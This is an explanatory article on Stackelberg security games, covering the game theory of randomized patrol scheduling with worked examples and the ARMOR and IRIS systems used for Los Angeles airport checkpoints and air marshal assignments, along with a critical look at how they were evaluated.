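# Stackelberg security games: how game theory schedules limited patrols and screening against attackers who watch and adapt

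## What a Stackelberg security game is

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who studies the guards before striking. The defender moves first by committing to a random schedule, which sets the probability of sending guards to each place. The attacker learns those probabilities and then chooses the target that suits him best. Solving the game means finding the schedule that leaves the defender best off after the attacker has made his choice. From 2007 onwards, security agencies, most of them American, used software based on this model to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals' flights and harbour patrols, and researchers tested it against poachers in wildlife parks. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied two firms competing in one market and argued that a firm able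 to commit to a production quantity before its rival profits from doing so.

### Too few guards, and someone watching

The earliest of these systems went into service at Los Angeles International Airport. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes an airport police force with too few officers to watch every road and terminal at all hours. Full screening would have required many more staff and delayed travellers. Some roads and terminals therefore go unwatched at any moment, and if the officers keep to a timetable, anyone who watches for a few weeks can work out which ones and when. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe and An, 2011) describes the same problem in ports, in forests where poachers work, and in efforts to stop the smuggling of weapons and drugs.

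A random schedule removes the pattern, but most ways of randomizing are poor. Rolling a fair die, for example, gives a quiet terminal the same protection as the busiest one. Pita and colleagues argue that a place where an attack would kill people deserves a higher probability of protection than one where it would cause only financial loss. How much higher depends on how the attacker would respond, because too much protection at the most valuable terminal would send the attacker to another one. Choosing the probabilities is therefore a problem for game theory.

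### Why it can pay to move first

In game theory, a game specifies what each side can do and what every combination of choices is worth to each side. These values are called payoffs; higher is better, and a negative payoff is a loss. A pure strategy is one specific course of action, such as sending dogs to terminals 1 and 3 today. A player's best response is whatever gives that player the highest payoff against what the other player does.

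Pita and colleagues illustrate the advantage of moving first with a two-player game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Row A gives the leader more than row B in either column (2 against 1, and 4 against 3), so the leader plays A. The follower can predict this and plays C, which gives him 1 where D would give him 0. This pair of choices, which gives the leader 2, is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

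Now suppose the leader chooses first, publicly and irrevocably. If it commits to B, the follower does better with D (2) than with C (0), and the leader gets 3. The leader would never play B in the simultaneous game, but committing to it here benefits the leader because it changes what the follower does. The commitment must be binding, though. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out for a nearly identical game that a mere announcement would achieve nothing, because the leader would always be tempted to switch to the better row and the follower, knowing this, would ignore the announcement.

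The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. An expected payoff is the average payoff under those probabilities. If the leader plays A and B half the time each, the follower expects 1/2 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D. The leader's expected payoff is then the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5.

The leader can do better than even odds. If it plays A with probability p, the follower expects p from C and 2(1 − p) from D, so he chooses D as long as p is no more than 2/3. The leader's payoff against D is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, so its best choice is to play A two thirds of the time, for 11/3, or about 3.67. At that point the follower is indifferent, since both columns give him 2/3, and the calculation assumes he chooses D. This assumption matters little here, because a leader who played A 66% of the time would make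 D strictly better for the follower and still get 3.66.

The follower observes the probabilities the leader has committed to, but not which action the leader then draws. Conitzer stresses this difference. If the leader tossed a coin to decide which row to commit to, and the follower saw how it landed, the follower would answer A with C and B with D, and the leader could never average more than 3. Similarly, an attacker who has watched an airport for months may know that dogs are at terminal 4 two days in three, but not whether they are there today.

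The gain in the example reflects a general result. Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They published a more general form of the theory in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues explain why the result holds in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014). The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in equilibrium. The follower then picks a best response, and if he breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff.

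The guarantee does not extend to fixed, predictable commitments. A rock, paper, scissors player who must announce a move first will lose every time, and a police force with a published timetable is in a similar position. The size of the gain also depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, committing to a mixed strategy has no advantage over the Nash equilibrium, as Conitzer notes. Attackers and defenders are rarely such exact opposites, since an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender.

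Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, they consider only the leader's mixed strategies to which that action is a best response, and find the one with the highest payoff for the leader. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The best commitment is the strategy with the highest payoff among these results. The method is fast as long as someone can list all the leader's pure strategies, which is impossible when an agency has thousands of flights to cover.

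### From the general game to guards and targets

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which the leader allocates protection and the follower chooses where to attack. Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, gave it a compact form. The defender has a number of resources, which are units of protection such as a dog team, a boat or a team of air marshals. A target is anything the attacker may attack. An attack on a target t has two possible outcomes, depending on whether a resource covers t at the time, and each outcome has a payoff for each side. That makes four numbers per target:

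- Dcov(t) and Dunc(t), the defender's payoffs when t is covered and when it is uncovered;
- Acov(t) and Aunc(t), the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases.

Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so Dcov(t) is greater than Dunc(t), and Aunc(t) is greater than Acov(t). The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is covered, not on which other targets had guards that day or whether one team or two stood at the attacked target. This is a simplification, since a guard at one terminal might in fact run to the next, but it means the defender doesn't need a payoff for every combination of allocation and attack.

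For the same reason a mixed strategy boils down to one number per target, its coverage: the probability x(t) that a resource is protecting t when the attack comes. Korzhyk and colleagues give a simple case with three targets. If the defender covers targets 1 and 2 on half the days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, coverage is 1/2 for target 1, 1 for target 2 and 1/2 for target 3. The list of these numbers is the coverage vector, written x. Given x, an attack on t has the expected payoffs

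D(t, x) = x(t) · Dcov(t) + (1 − x(t)) · Dunc(t) for the defender, and

A(t, x) = x(t) · Acov(t) + (1 − x(t)) · Aunc(t) for the attacker.

The usual solution of the game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It consists of a coverage vector x\* and a target t\* that meet three conditions:

- The attacker responds optimally. No target gives him more than t\* does: A(t\*, x\*) ≥ A(t, x\*) for every target t.
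- He breaks ties in the defender's favour. If several targets give him that same highest payoff, t\* is the one among them with the highest D(t, x\*).
- The defender's commitment is optimal. No other coverage vector that it could carry out would give it more, once the attacker had responded to that vector by the same two rules.

The word "strong" refers to the tie-breaking rule. In the "weak" version the attacker breaks ties against the defender, and a solution may not exist. In the two-by-two game, for example, a leader facing such a follower can always improve by raising the probability of A closer to two thirds, but at exactly two thirds the follower switches to C and the leader's payoff drops to 5/3. No commitment is therefore best. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, which is largely why researchers adopted it.

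### Four targets and two dog teams

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field's first decade, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. There are four targets and two resources, and each resource can protect any one target. The targets could be airport terminals and the resources dog teams.

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
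| Defender, if covered | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Terminal 4 is the most valuable target. If the attacker strikes there when no dogs are present, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 10. If a dog team is there, the defender loses 2 and the attacker loses 5.

With no protection anywhere the attacker goes to target 4. Every unit of coverage there takes 15 off his expected payoff, the distance between 10 and −5, so a coverage of 0.4 brings the target down to 4 and level with target 3. From that point the defender has to cover both, because protecting only one would send him to the other. When the two of them are down to 2, target 2 becomes equally attractive and needs coverage as well. At 1, target 1 joins them. The defender can go on pushing all four down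 together until it has used up its two teams, and this happens when every target is worth exactly 0 to the attacker. Coverage is then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which adds up to 2. The arithmetic is easy to check:

| Target | Coverage | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 · (−1) + 1/2 · 1 = 0 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · (−1) = −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 · (−4) + 2/3 · 2 = 0 | 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · (−2) = −5/3 |
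| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 · (−4) + 1/2 · 4 = 0 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · (−3) = −3/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 · (−5) + 1/3 · 10 = 0 | 2/3 · (−2) + 1/3 · (−10) = −14/3 |

The attacker is indifferent among all four. By the tie-breaking rule he attacks target 1, and the defender loses 1/2.

This schedule is optimal. Reducing every target's value to the attacker to 0 takes both teams in full, so no schedule can push all four below 0, and the attacker can always find a target worth at least 0 to him. The coverage of the target he picks can be no higher than in the table, since any more would make it worth less than 0. The defender therefore loses at least the amount in the last column for that target. The smallest loss in that column is 1/2, so no schedule can bring the defender's loss below 1/2.

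Target 1 matters least to both sides, yet it gets more protection than target 2 because an attacker loses less if he meets the dogs there. At target 2 he loses 4, so a one-in-three chance of meeting them is enough to make an attack worthless to him. At target 1 he loses only 1, so the chance has to be one in two. A planner who assigned dogs by the terminals' importance alone would wrongly give target 2 more coverage than target 1.

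A coverage vector is not yet a schedule, because a dog team can't be split between targets. The defender can turn it into one by rolling a die in private each morning. The teams go to targets 1 and 3 on a roll of 1 or 2, to targets 1 and 4 on a 3, to targets 2 and 4 on a 4 or 5, and to targets 3 and 4 on a 6. Target 4 then has dogs on four rolls out of six, target 2 on two, and the others on three. When the resources are identical and can go anywhere, a lottery like this exists for every coverage vector that adds up to no more than the number of resources. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same fact and extends the model to defence drones over cities. Such a lottery may not exist when there are scheduling constraints, which are rules on which targets one resource can cover together. For example, an air marshal who flies out has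 to fly back.

Two simpler policies show how much the optimal schedule helps. If the defender sends its teams to the same two targets every day, its best choice is targets 3 and 4. The attacker sees this and goes to target 2, where he gets 2 and the defender loses 2. Any other fixed pair is worse, because the defender loses 3 if target 3 is left open and 10 if target 4 is. If the defender instead randomises evenly, every target has a coverage of 1/2. Targets 1 and 3 are then worth 0 to the attacker and target 2 is worth −1, but target 4 is worth 2.5, so he attacks it and the defender loses 6 on average. That is three times the loss under the best fixed schedule and twelve times the loss under the optimal one. Randomising protects very little here unless the defender chooses the weights with the attacker's response in mind.

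Commitment also helps the defender in this game in a way that good weights alone would not. Suppose the attacker could not watch, and both sides chose at the same time. The coverage in the Nash equilibrium would be exactly the same, but the attacker would spread his attacks over the four targets in the proportions 24 : 24 : 8 : 3, because any more predictable choice would let the defender move its dogs to meet him. The defender's average loss would be 78/59, or about 1.32. If the attacker can see the schedule, the defender can steer him to target 1 by taking three percentage points of coverage away from it and giving one to each of the others. Target 1 is then worth 0.06 to the attacker and every other target is worth less than 0, so he attacks target 1, and the defender loses 0.53. Small shifts like this are also the standard defence of the tie-breaking rule, because they let the defender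 come as close as it likes to the ideal result without relying on the attacker's goodwill. They do rely on the attacker noticing very small differences. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost every finite Stackelberg game, an optimal commitment that randomizes depends on a tie of this kind, and the leader would do worse if the tie broke the other way.

### What has to be true for this to work

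The model assumes that the defender knows both sides' payoffs. In the four-target table, the defender's own eight numbers are hard enough to settle, and the attacker's eight are guesses about somebody the police have probably never met. Korzhyk and colleagues call this assumption an approximation at best. They also point out that only the defender needs to know the other side's payoffs, since the attacker can respond optimally to the schedule without knowing what the defender values.

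The model also assumes that the attacker always chooses the best target, even when it is better by only 0.06. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) consider the combination of perfect observation and perfect choice implausible in most realistic applications. One of them, Christopher Kiekintveld, was lead author of the 2009 paper that put the game in its compact form, so the criticism comes from inside the field. Tambe and An had already written in 2011 that such assumptions about knowledge and rationality could be wrong in practice.

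An attacker also cannot observe the coverage probabilities directly. He sees only whether dogs are present on a given day, and ten visits to terminal 4 would not reliably tell him whether its coverage is 2/3 or 1/2. Korzhyk and colleagues add that some protection, such as undercover officers, is hard to observe by design, and that an attacker may decide surveillance is not worthwhile.

Finally, the guards have to go where the schedule sends them. Suppose each dog team misses one day in ten, through illness or a call elsewhere, and the attacker knows it. Coverage at target 4 falls from 2/3 to 0.6. Attacking it is now worth 1 to him, more than attacking any other target, so he does. The defender's expected loss rises from 1/2 to 5.2.

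## Los Angeles airport: checkpoints and dog patrols (ARMOR, 2007)

The police at Los Angeles International Airport needed one schedule for when to put vehicle checkpoints on which of its six inbound roads, and another for which of its eight terminals would get a dog team. Milind Tambe led the group at the University of Southern California (USC) that worked on both schedules. He recalls in Lo's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, an interview from about 2012, that the police worried most about a car bomb and the surveillance that might come before it.

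*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and worked through the locations in a fixed, repeating order. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers varied the cycle a little but never put a checkpoint on the same road two days running. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on Monday therefore knew that road would be clear on Tuesday.

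USC's Viterbi engineering school credits Erroll Southers, a former FBI agent, with the idea for the project. He worked at CREATE, a research centre on terrorism risk funded by the Department of Homeland Security, and had looked at the checkpoints and judged them vulnerable. In April 2007 Praveen Paruchuri, whose doctoral thesis supplied the core algorithm, presented the work to police officers. The researchers called the software ARMOR, for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes. The police saw a demonstration in July and began using its schedules for checkpoints in August and for dog patrols in November.

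### Several attackers, one schedule

The game in the previous section has a single attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. But airport police may face terrorists, smugglers or petty criminals, and they have to set the schedule before they know who is coming. A Bayesian Stackelberg game represents this uncertainty with attacker types, each with its own payoffs and its own probability of being the one the defender faces. The defender commits to one mixed strategy for all types, each type responds in the way that is best for it, and the defender maximizes its payoff averaged over the types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) starts from this definition and studies a leader who has to learn about the types.

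In an example from Pita and colleagues, the attacker has a 20% chance of being hard-core and well financed and an 80% chance of being an amateur. For each type, the payoffs on a road depended on the damage an attack via that road could do, the attacker's capability, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him. That chance falls as traffic gets heavier. An attacker could also choose not to attack, and might gain something from the publicity even if captured.

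The four-target example now has two types of attacker. The expert is the attacker from the previous section, and the amateur does not care which terminal he hits. The amateur gets 1 if there are no dogs and −1 if there are, so he goes wherever dogs are least likely to be. For simplicity, the defender's losses at each terminal do not depend on which type attacks.

| Coverage of terminals 1 to 4 | Loss against the expert | Loss against the amateur | Average loss, 20% experts |
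|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the expert: 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Best against the amateur: 0.50 everywhere | 6.00 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Best against the mixture: 0.43, 0.43, 0.48, 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first schedule leaves terminal 2 with the least protection, and the amateur attacks it. The second, the even lottery, does as badly against the expert as before. The third moves just enough coverage to terminal 2 to make terminal 1 as good a choice for the amateur as terminal 2. Both types then attack terminal 1, where the defender loses least. Protecting against the amateur lowers the defender's payoff against the expert by only 0.07.

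### One linear program for every combination of responses

That third schedule is harder to find than the first. With one attacker type, Conitzer and Sandholm's method from the previous section needs one linear program for each possible attacker response. Conitzer and Korzhyk call this the standard approach in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* and show that the separate programs can be merged into one.

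To use it with several types, one first has to turn the Bayesian game into an ordinary game. The Harsanyi transformation does this by replacing all the types with a single composite attacker. Each of this attacker's actions specifies a response for every type, such as "the expert attacks terminal 1 and the amateur attacks terminal 2". The composite attacker's payoffs are the average of the types' payoffs, weighted by the types' probabilities.

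Two types with four targets each make 16 such actions, and therefore 16 linear programs. A third type would make it 64 and a fourth 256. The largest airport game had 784 possible allocations of dog teams and eight responses for each type, and the police wanted four types. The composite attacker then has 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 actions, so the method requires solving 4,096 linear programs, each with 784 variables and 4,096 constraints. Conitzer and Sandholm had also proved that the Bayesian problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

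### How DOBSS works

The algorithm in ARMOR is called DOBSS, for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, derive it in three steps. The first is to write the defender's whole problem as one optimization, in which the solver chooses the schedule and the attackers' responses together. The known quantities are

- p(k), the probability of facing type k;
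- D(k, i, j) and A(k, i, j), the payoffs to the defender and to an attacker of type k when the defender uses allocation i and the attacker chooses response j;
- M, a very large number.

The solver has to find

- s(i), the probability of using allocation i;
- q(k, j), which is 1 if type k chooses response j and 0 if not;
- b(k), the highest payoff that type k can get.

The objective is the defender's average payoff:

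maximize the sum, over all k, i and j, of p(k) · D(k, i, j) · s(i) · q(k, j).

Two constraints are bookkeeping. The probabilities s(i) must add up to 1, and for each type exactly one q(k, j) must be 1. The third constraint makes every type play a best response. For each type k and each response j, writing A(k, j) for the sum over i of A(k, i, j) · s(i), which is what response j is worth to type k under the schedule, it requires

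0 ≤ b(k) − A(k, j) ≤ (1 − q(k, j)) · M.

The left-hand inequality makes b(k) at least as large as the value of every response. The right-hand one limits how far b(k) can exceed that value. For a response the type does not choose, q(k, j) is 0 and the limit is M, which is too large to have any effect. For the response it does choose, the limit is 0, so b(k) must equal its value. The chosen response is therefore worth at least as much as any other.

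Under the third schedule in the table, terminals 1 and 2 are each worth 0.14 to the amateur, terminal 3 is worth 0.03 and terminal 4 is worth −0.31. If the solver set his response to terminal 3, b would have to equal 0.03 and also be at least 0.14, which is impossible. Terminals 1 and 2 both satisfy the constraints. The solver picks terminal 1 because it is better for the defender, so the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium needs no separate constraint.

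The second step is to handle the types separately. The program above gives each type its own payoffs and responses instead of combining the types into one composite attacker. The expert's best target under a given schedule does not depend on what the amateur does, so a combined response is optimal exactly when each type's part of it is optimal. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same best value and that a solution to one gives a solution to the other. In the airport game, handling the types separately requires 4 × 8 = 32 best-response constraints instead of 4,096.

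One obstacle remains. The objective multiplies two unknowns, s(i) and q(k, j), and solvers handle products of unknowns badly. The third step replaces each product with a new variable, z(k, i, j) = s(i) · q(k, j). For each type, z can be pictured as a table with a row for every allocation and a column for every response. The whole schedule sits in the column of the response that the type chooses, and the other columns hold zeros. The objective is now a sum of known numbers times single unknowns, so it is linear. New constraints keep the tables consistent:

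- the entries in each type's table add up to 1;
- the column that q marks as chosen holds all of that total;
- every row has the same sum in every type's table.

The last constraint matters most. A row's sum is the probability of that allocation, so the constraint forces all attacker types to face the same schedule. Without it, the solver could produce one randomized schedule for terrorists and another for smugglers, which the police could not carry out because they do not know which type is coming.

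The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial and free software can solve such programs. A typical solver fixes some of the whole-number variables, calculates a limit on how good any solution with those values could be, and discards that combination of values if the limit is no better than the best solution found so far.

The worst-case work for DOBSS still grows exponentially. The q variables in the airport game can be set in 4,096 ways, and in the worst case the solver would have to examine all of them. With only four types, each of those steps would even involve a larger linear program than the older method's, by the measure Paruchuri and colleagues use, the number of variables plus constraints. The theoretical advantage appears with more types. With four, DOBSS is faster because the solver can skip most of the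 combinations, while the older method has to work through every one.

Pita and colleagues ran DOBSS and the older method on a week of the airport's dog-patrol games with a limit of 20 minutes. Within that limit, the older method could handle at most two attacker types, while DOBSS solved the game with all four within 80 seconds. In smaller test games with ten targets, one resource and four attacker types, Jain and colleagues measured 5,138 seconds for the older method and about half a second for DOBSS. By 2010 ARMOR had moved to a newer solver, ERASER-C, which works with the coverage of each target instead of listing whole allocations.

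### From probabilities to a daily schedule

ARMOR consisted of two desktop programs, one for checkpoints and one for dogs. For security, the police ran them on computers with no network connection. An officer entered the number of checkpoints or dog teams available, the length of each time slot and the number of days to plan. Police experts had supplied formulas, which remain confidential, for calculating the attackers' payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, so officers did not have to type in the payoffs each time. The software built and solved a separate game for each time slot.

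The solution is a set of probabilities, which the software turns into a list of places for the officers. Pita and colleagues give an example with three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints. Suppose the best mixed strategy is to guard A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. For each time slot, the software separately draws one of the three pairs at those odds and puts it in a spreadsheet.

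Officers could override the result by forcing a checkpoint at a given time and place, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of slots. The designers thought this essential because the police might have a tip about a particular road. New intelligence could also go into the game itself, as a higher payoff for a threatened target, an extra attacker type, or a change in the probabilities of the types.

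Overrides can ruin the schedule if officers use them often. In the three-road example, the original lottery puts a checkpoint on road C 30% of the time. If officers always forbid C, the only pair left is A and B, and an attacker who notices can drive in by C without risk. The software displayed an alert when someone forced a combination the optimal strategy rarely used or forbade one it used often, but it did not block the change. Pita and colleagues left subtler conflicts between overrides and the optimal strategy for future work.

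In the first years the danger hardly arose. Taylor and colleagues and Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to modify the schedules, and take this as a sign of confidence in them. It could also mean that officers rarely had better information, or that accepting the output was less work. The police did object to the level of detail in the first dog schedules, and preferred a looser version that left them room to react to events.

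### What the evaluations found

In the best-known result, Pita and colleagues used the airport's own game models to compare dog patrols scheduled by DOBSS with a uniform lottery that gives every terminal the same chance of a dog team. The models assumed that the attacker responded optimally in both cases. On the Friday of the test week, the police's payoff was −1.47 with six teams under the uniform lottery, 1.37 with three teams under DOBSS, and 4.50 with six teams under DOBSS.

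DOBSS could not have lost with equal numbers of teams, because it maximizes the quantity that the test measures. The informative result is the size of its advantage, which was large enough for three teams to beat six. That advantage depends on the airport's payoffs as the police estimated them, and it would carry over to real attacks only if those estimates were right and attackers chose as the model predicts. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues likewise claim optimality only "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

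The police had also not been using a uniform lottery, so Jain and colleagues simulated schedules like the old ones, with one checkpoint to cover five roads, random target values, and an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. The game-theoretic schedule did better than a fixed cycle and a lottery that never repeated a road on consecutive days. This comparison is fairer, though it is still based on simulation.

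Pita and colleagues also varied the proportions of two attacker types and found little or no change in the strategy while either type's probability was between 10% and 90%. Similarly, in the four-target example, the schedule in the last row of the table stays optimal for any share of experts from about 7% to 93%, because throughout that range the defender's best plan is to draw both types to terminal 1. This is reassuring for the police, who can only guess at the proportions. However, the airport's real attacker types are secret, so the published test covers only two stand-ins.

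Taylor and colleagues tested how much the strategies depended on the payoffs by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The strategies for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the strategy for two changed slightly. They also found that the police's payoff changed little whether an attacker with several equally good targets chose the one best for the police, the one worst for them, or one at random.

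The payoff test is weaker than it looks because it didn't vary the attacker's payoffs. In the four-target game with only the expert, quadrupling the defender's losses from uncovered attacks doesn't alter the schedule, since the expert's choices depend on his own payoffs. A small error in his payoffs matters far more. If an unprotected terminal 4 is worth 12 to him instead of 10, he prefers it to the other three under the original schedule, and the defender's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 4.67. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the optimal schedule arbitrarily.

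Evidence from the airport itself is thinner. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 at which officers at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints found guns. At one stop, on January 9, they found 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle, some of them loaded. Most of the others involved a single gun, and three of the seven led to no arrest. The list does not support Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that "potential attackers are being caught at a high rate", because it does not show that any of these people planned an attack, and nobody knows how many weapons passed on unguarded roads. ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by that month, so if January was typical, officers found guns in roughly one vehicle in 2,400.

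Jain and colleagues also compare the 15 months before ARMOR with the whole of 2008. Drug offences detected at checkpoints rose from 4 to 30, and total violations also rose substantially. They warn against reading much into this, because a larger security budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that the new system took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, and that airport employees were now searched more often, which they were not used to. More checkpoints and different searches could explain the increase even if game theory contributed nothing.

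James Butts, who directed the airport police, said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and Southers told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Southers was not a neutral witness, since he had started the project and, according to Security Management's *software randomizes airport patrols* (2008), was both an assistant chief of the airport police and associate director of CREATE, which funded the research. Taylor and colleagues also cite a review by Israeli transport security experts, who judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences.

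None of this measures deterrence, which was the main purpose. Laboratory experiments with a "pirates and treasure" game, described in a later section, tested how people respond to such schedules, but the players were not terrorists. Jain and colleagues explain that they ran no controlled trial at the airport because they would have had to alternate the old and new schedules for months while everything else stayed constant, and attackers watching the airport would have seen a mixture of the two.

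### Use since the trial

ARMOR's trial period ended in February 2008 and the police kept the system. Tambe told Lo in about 2012 that it was "still in operation" after five years and that his group was about to meet the police to discuss improvements. He also said that the passenger numbers and other data in the system needed updating, which matters because the quality of the schedules depends on the payoffs entered. There appears to be no later public confirmation that the police use ARMOR, and no announcement that they have retired it, so whether they still use it in 2026 is unknown.

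## US air marshals: assigning teams to flights (IRIS, 2009)

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed, undercover officers on commercial flights within, into and out of the United States. In 2009 US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and more than 2,000 international flights a day, far more than the service could cover. An attacker who could work out which flights had no marshals could simply book one, so the service, like the airport police, needed a weighted lottery to assign its teams.

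The USC group that had built ARMOR produced a scheduling program for the service called IRIS, short for Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) give three reasons why ARMOR was unsuitable. There were too many flights for its solver to handle, and too many for anyone to enter four payoffs for each by hand. Marshals, unlike dog teams, also end up wherever their flights land.

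### Working with coverage alone

DOBSS, the airport's solver, needs a list of every possible allocation of the defender's resources. There were at most 784 at the airport. Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that 10 resources and 100 targets give 1.7 × 10^13 possible allocations, and an airline timetable has thousands of targets.

The compact form from the first section avoids the list of allocations, because a solver can find one coverage probability per target and work out the allocations later. Kiekintveld and colleagues give two algorithms for finding these probabilities. ERASER is a mixed-integer linear program that treats the attacker's choice much as DOBSS does, but uses coverage probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole allocations. ORIGAMI is simpler and faster, and is the procedure used to solve the four-target example by hand in the first section.

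ORIGAMI sorts the targets by what an uncovered attack is worth to the attacker, then pushes the most attractive ones down together, adding each further target as they draw level with it. To bring a target t down to a value v for the attacker, the defender needs a coverage of

x(t) = (Aunc(t) − v) / (Aunc(t) − Acov(t)).

For the four-target example, the formula gives these coverages at each step.

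| Attacker's best payoff | Target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Total coverage spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 8/15 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 3/8 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.00 |

When the attacker's payoff has fallen to 1, all four targets are tied and the defender has 0.86 of a team left out of two. Lowering the payoff by another point at all four targets takes 1/15 + 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/2 of a team, which uses up the remainder. More than half of it goes to target 1, where dogs make the least difference to the attacker.

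ORIGAMI also stops if a target's coverage reaches 1, because more patrols can't make that target any less attractive. This would happen with three dog teams. Target 1 would have dogs at all times, every target would be worth −1 to the attacker, and about 0.14 of a team would be left over.

As with the schedule in the first section, the result is optimal because extra coverage for the attacked target would have to come from another tied target, and the attacker would go there instead. Coverage on a target outside the tie is wasted, since the attacker would not have chosen it anyway. The defender's payoffs matter only at the end, to determine which of the tied targets the attacker picks. The procedure depends on having a single attacker type. With the expert and the amateur of the previous section, coverage that makes the targets equally attractive to one would not do so for the other.

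In random games with five resources and 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. With 25 resources and 3,000 targets, where a list of allocations would have more than 10^60 entries, ERASER took about 13 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In one trial, ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in an hour and a half.

### A team that flies out has to fly back

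ORIGAMI assumes that any resource can go to any target. But air marshals fly tours, sequences of flights that bring them home again, so some coverage vectors are impossible.

Suppose the four targets are flights with the same payoffs as before. Instead of two dog teams there is one team of marshals, which flies out on one flight and back on another. The team covers two flights, so total coverage is still 2 and ORIGAMI still gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Whether the service can carry this out depends on the timetable. It can if flights 1 and 3 both go to the same city and flights 2 and 4 both come back from it later. The outbound coverages then add up to 1, as do the return coverages, so the service can toss a coin to choose the outbound flight and roll a die to choose the return.

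Now suppose that flight 1 goes to a city from which only flight 2 returns, and flight 3 to a city from which only flight 4 returns. Marshals who take flight 1 must return on flight 2, so the two flights get equal coverage, and the service can no longer cover them 1/2 and 1/3 of the time. Its best schedule sends the team on flights 1 and 2 about 35% of the time and on flights 3 and 4 the other 65%. Flights 1 and 4 are then worth 0.29 each to the attacker, and the others are worth less. He attacks flight 1, and the defender loses 0.65 instead of 0.50.

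Tsai and colleagues explain that treating each pair of flights as a single target can leave valuable flights underprotected. Suppose one pair consists of two flights of medium value, and another consists of an extremely valuable flight and a nearly worthless one. If the two pairs have the same total value, the marshals will divide their time evenly between them. But the attacker doesn't have to fly home, so he can attack only the valuable flight.

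IRIS instead used ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER that assigns probabilities to tours. The coverage of a flight is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that include it. ERASER-C also allows for teams that can fly different tours, for example because they live in different cities. It solves the two-city example correctly, but it can give wrong answers when tours overlap in more complicated ways.

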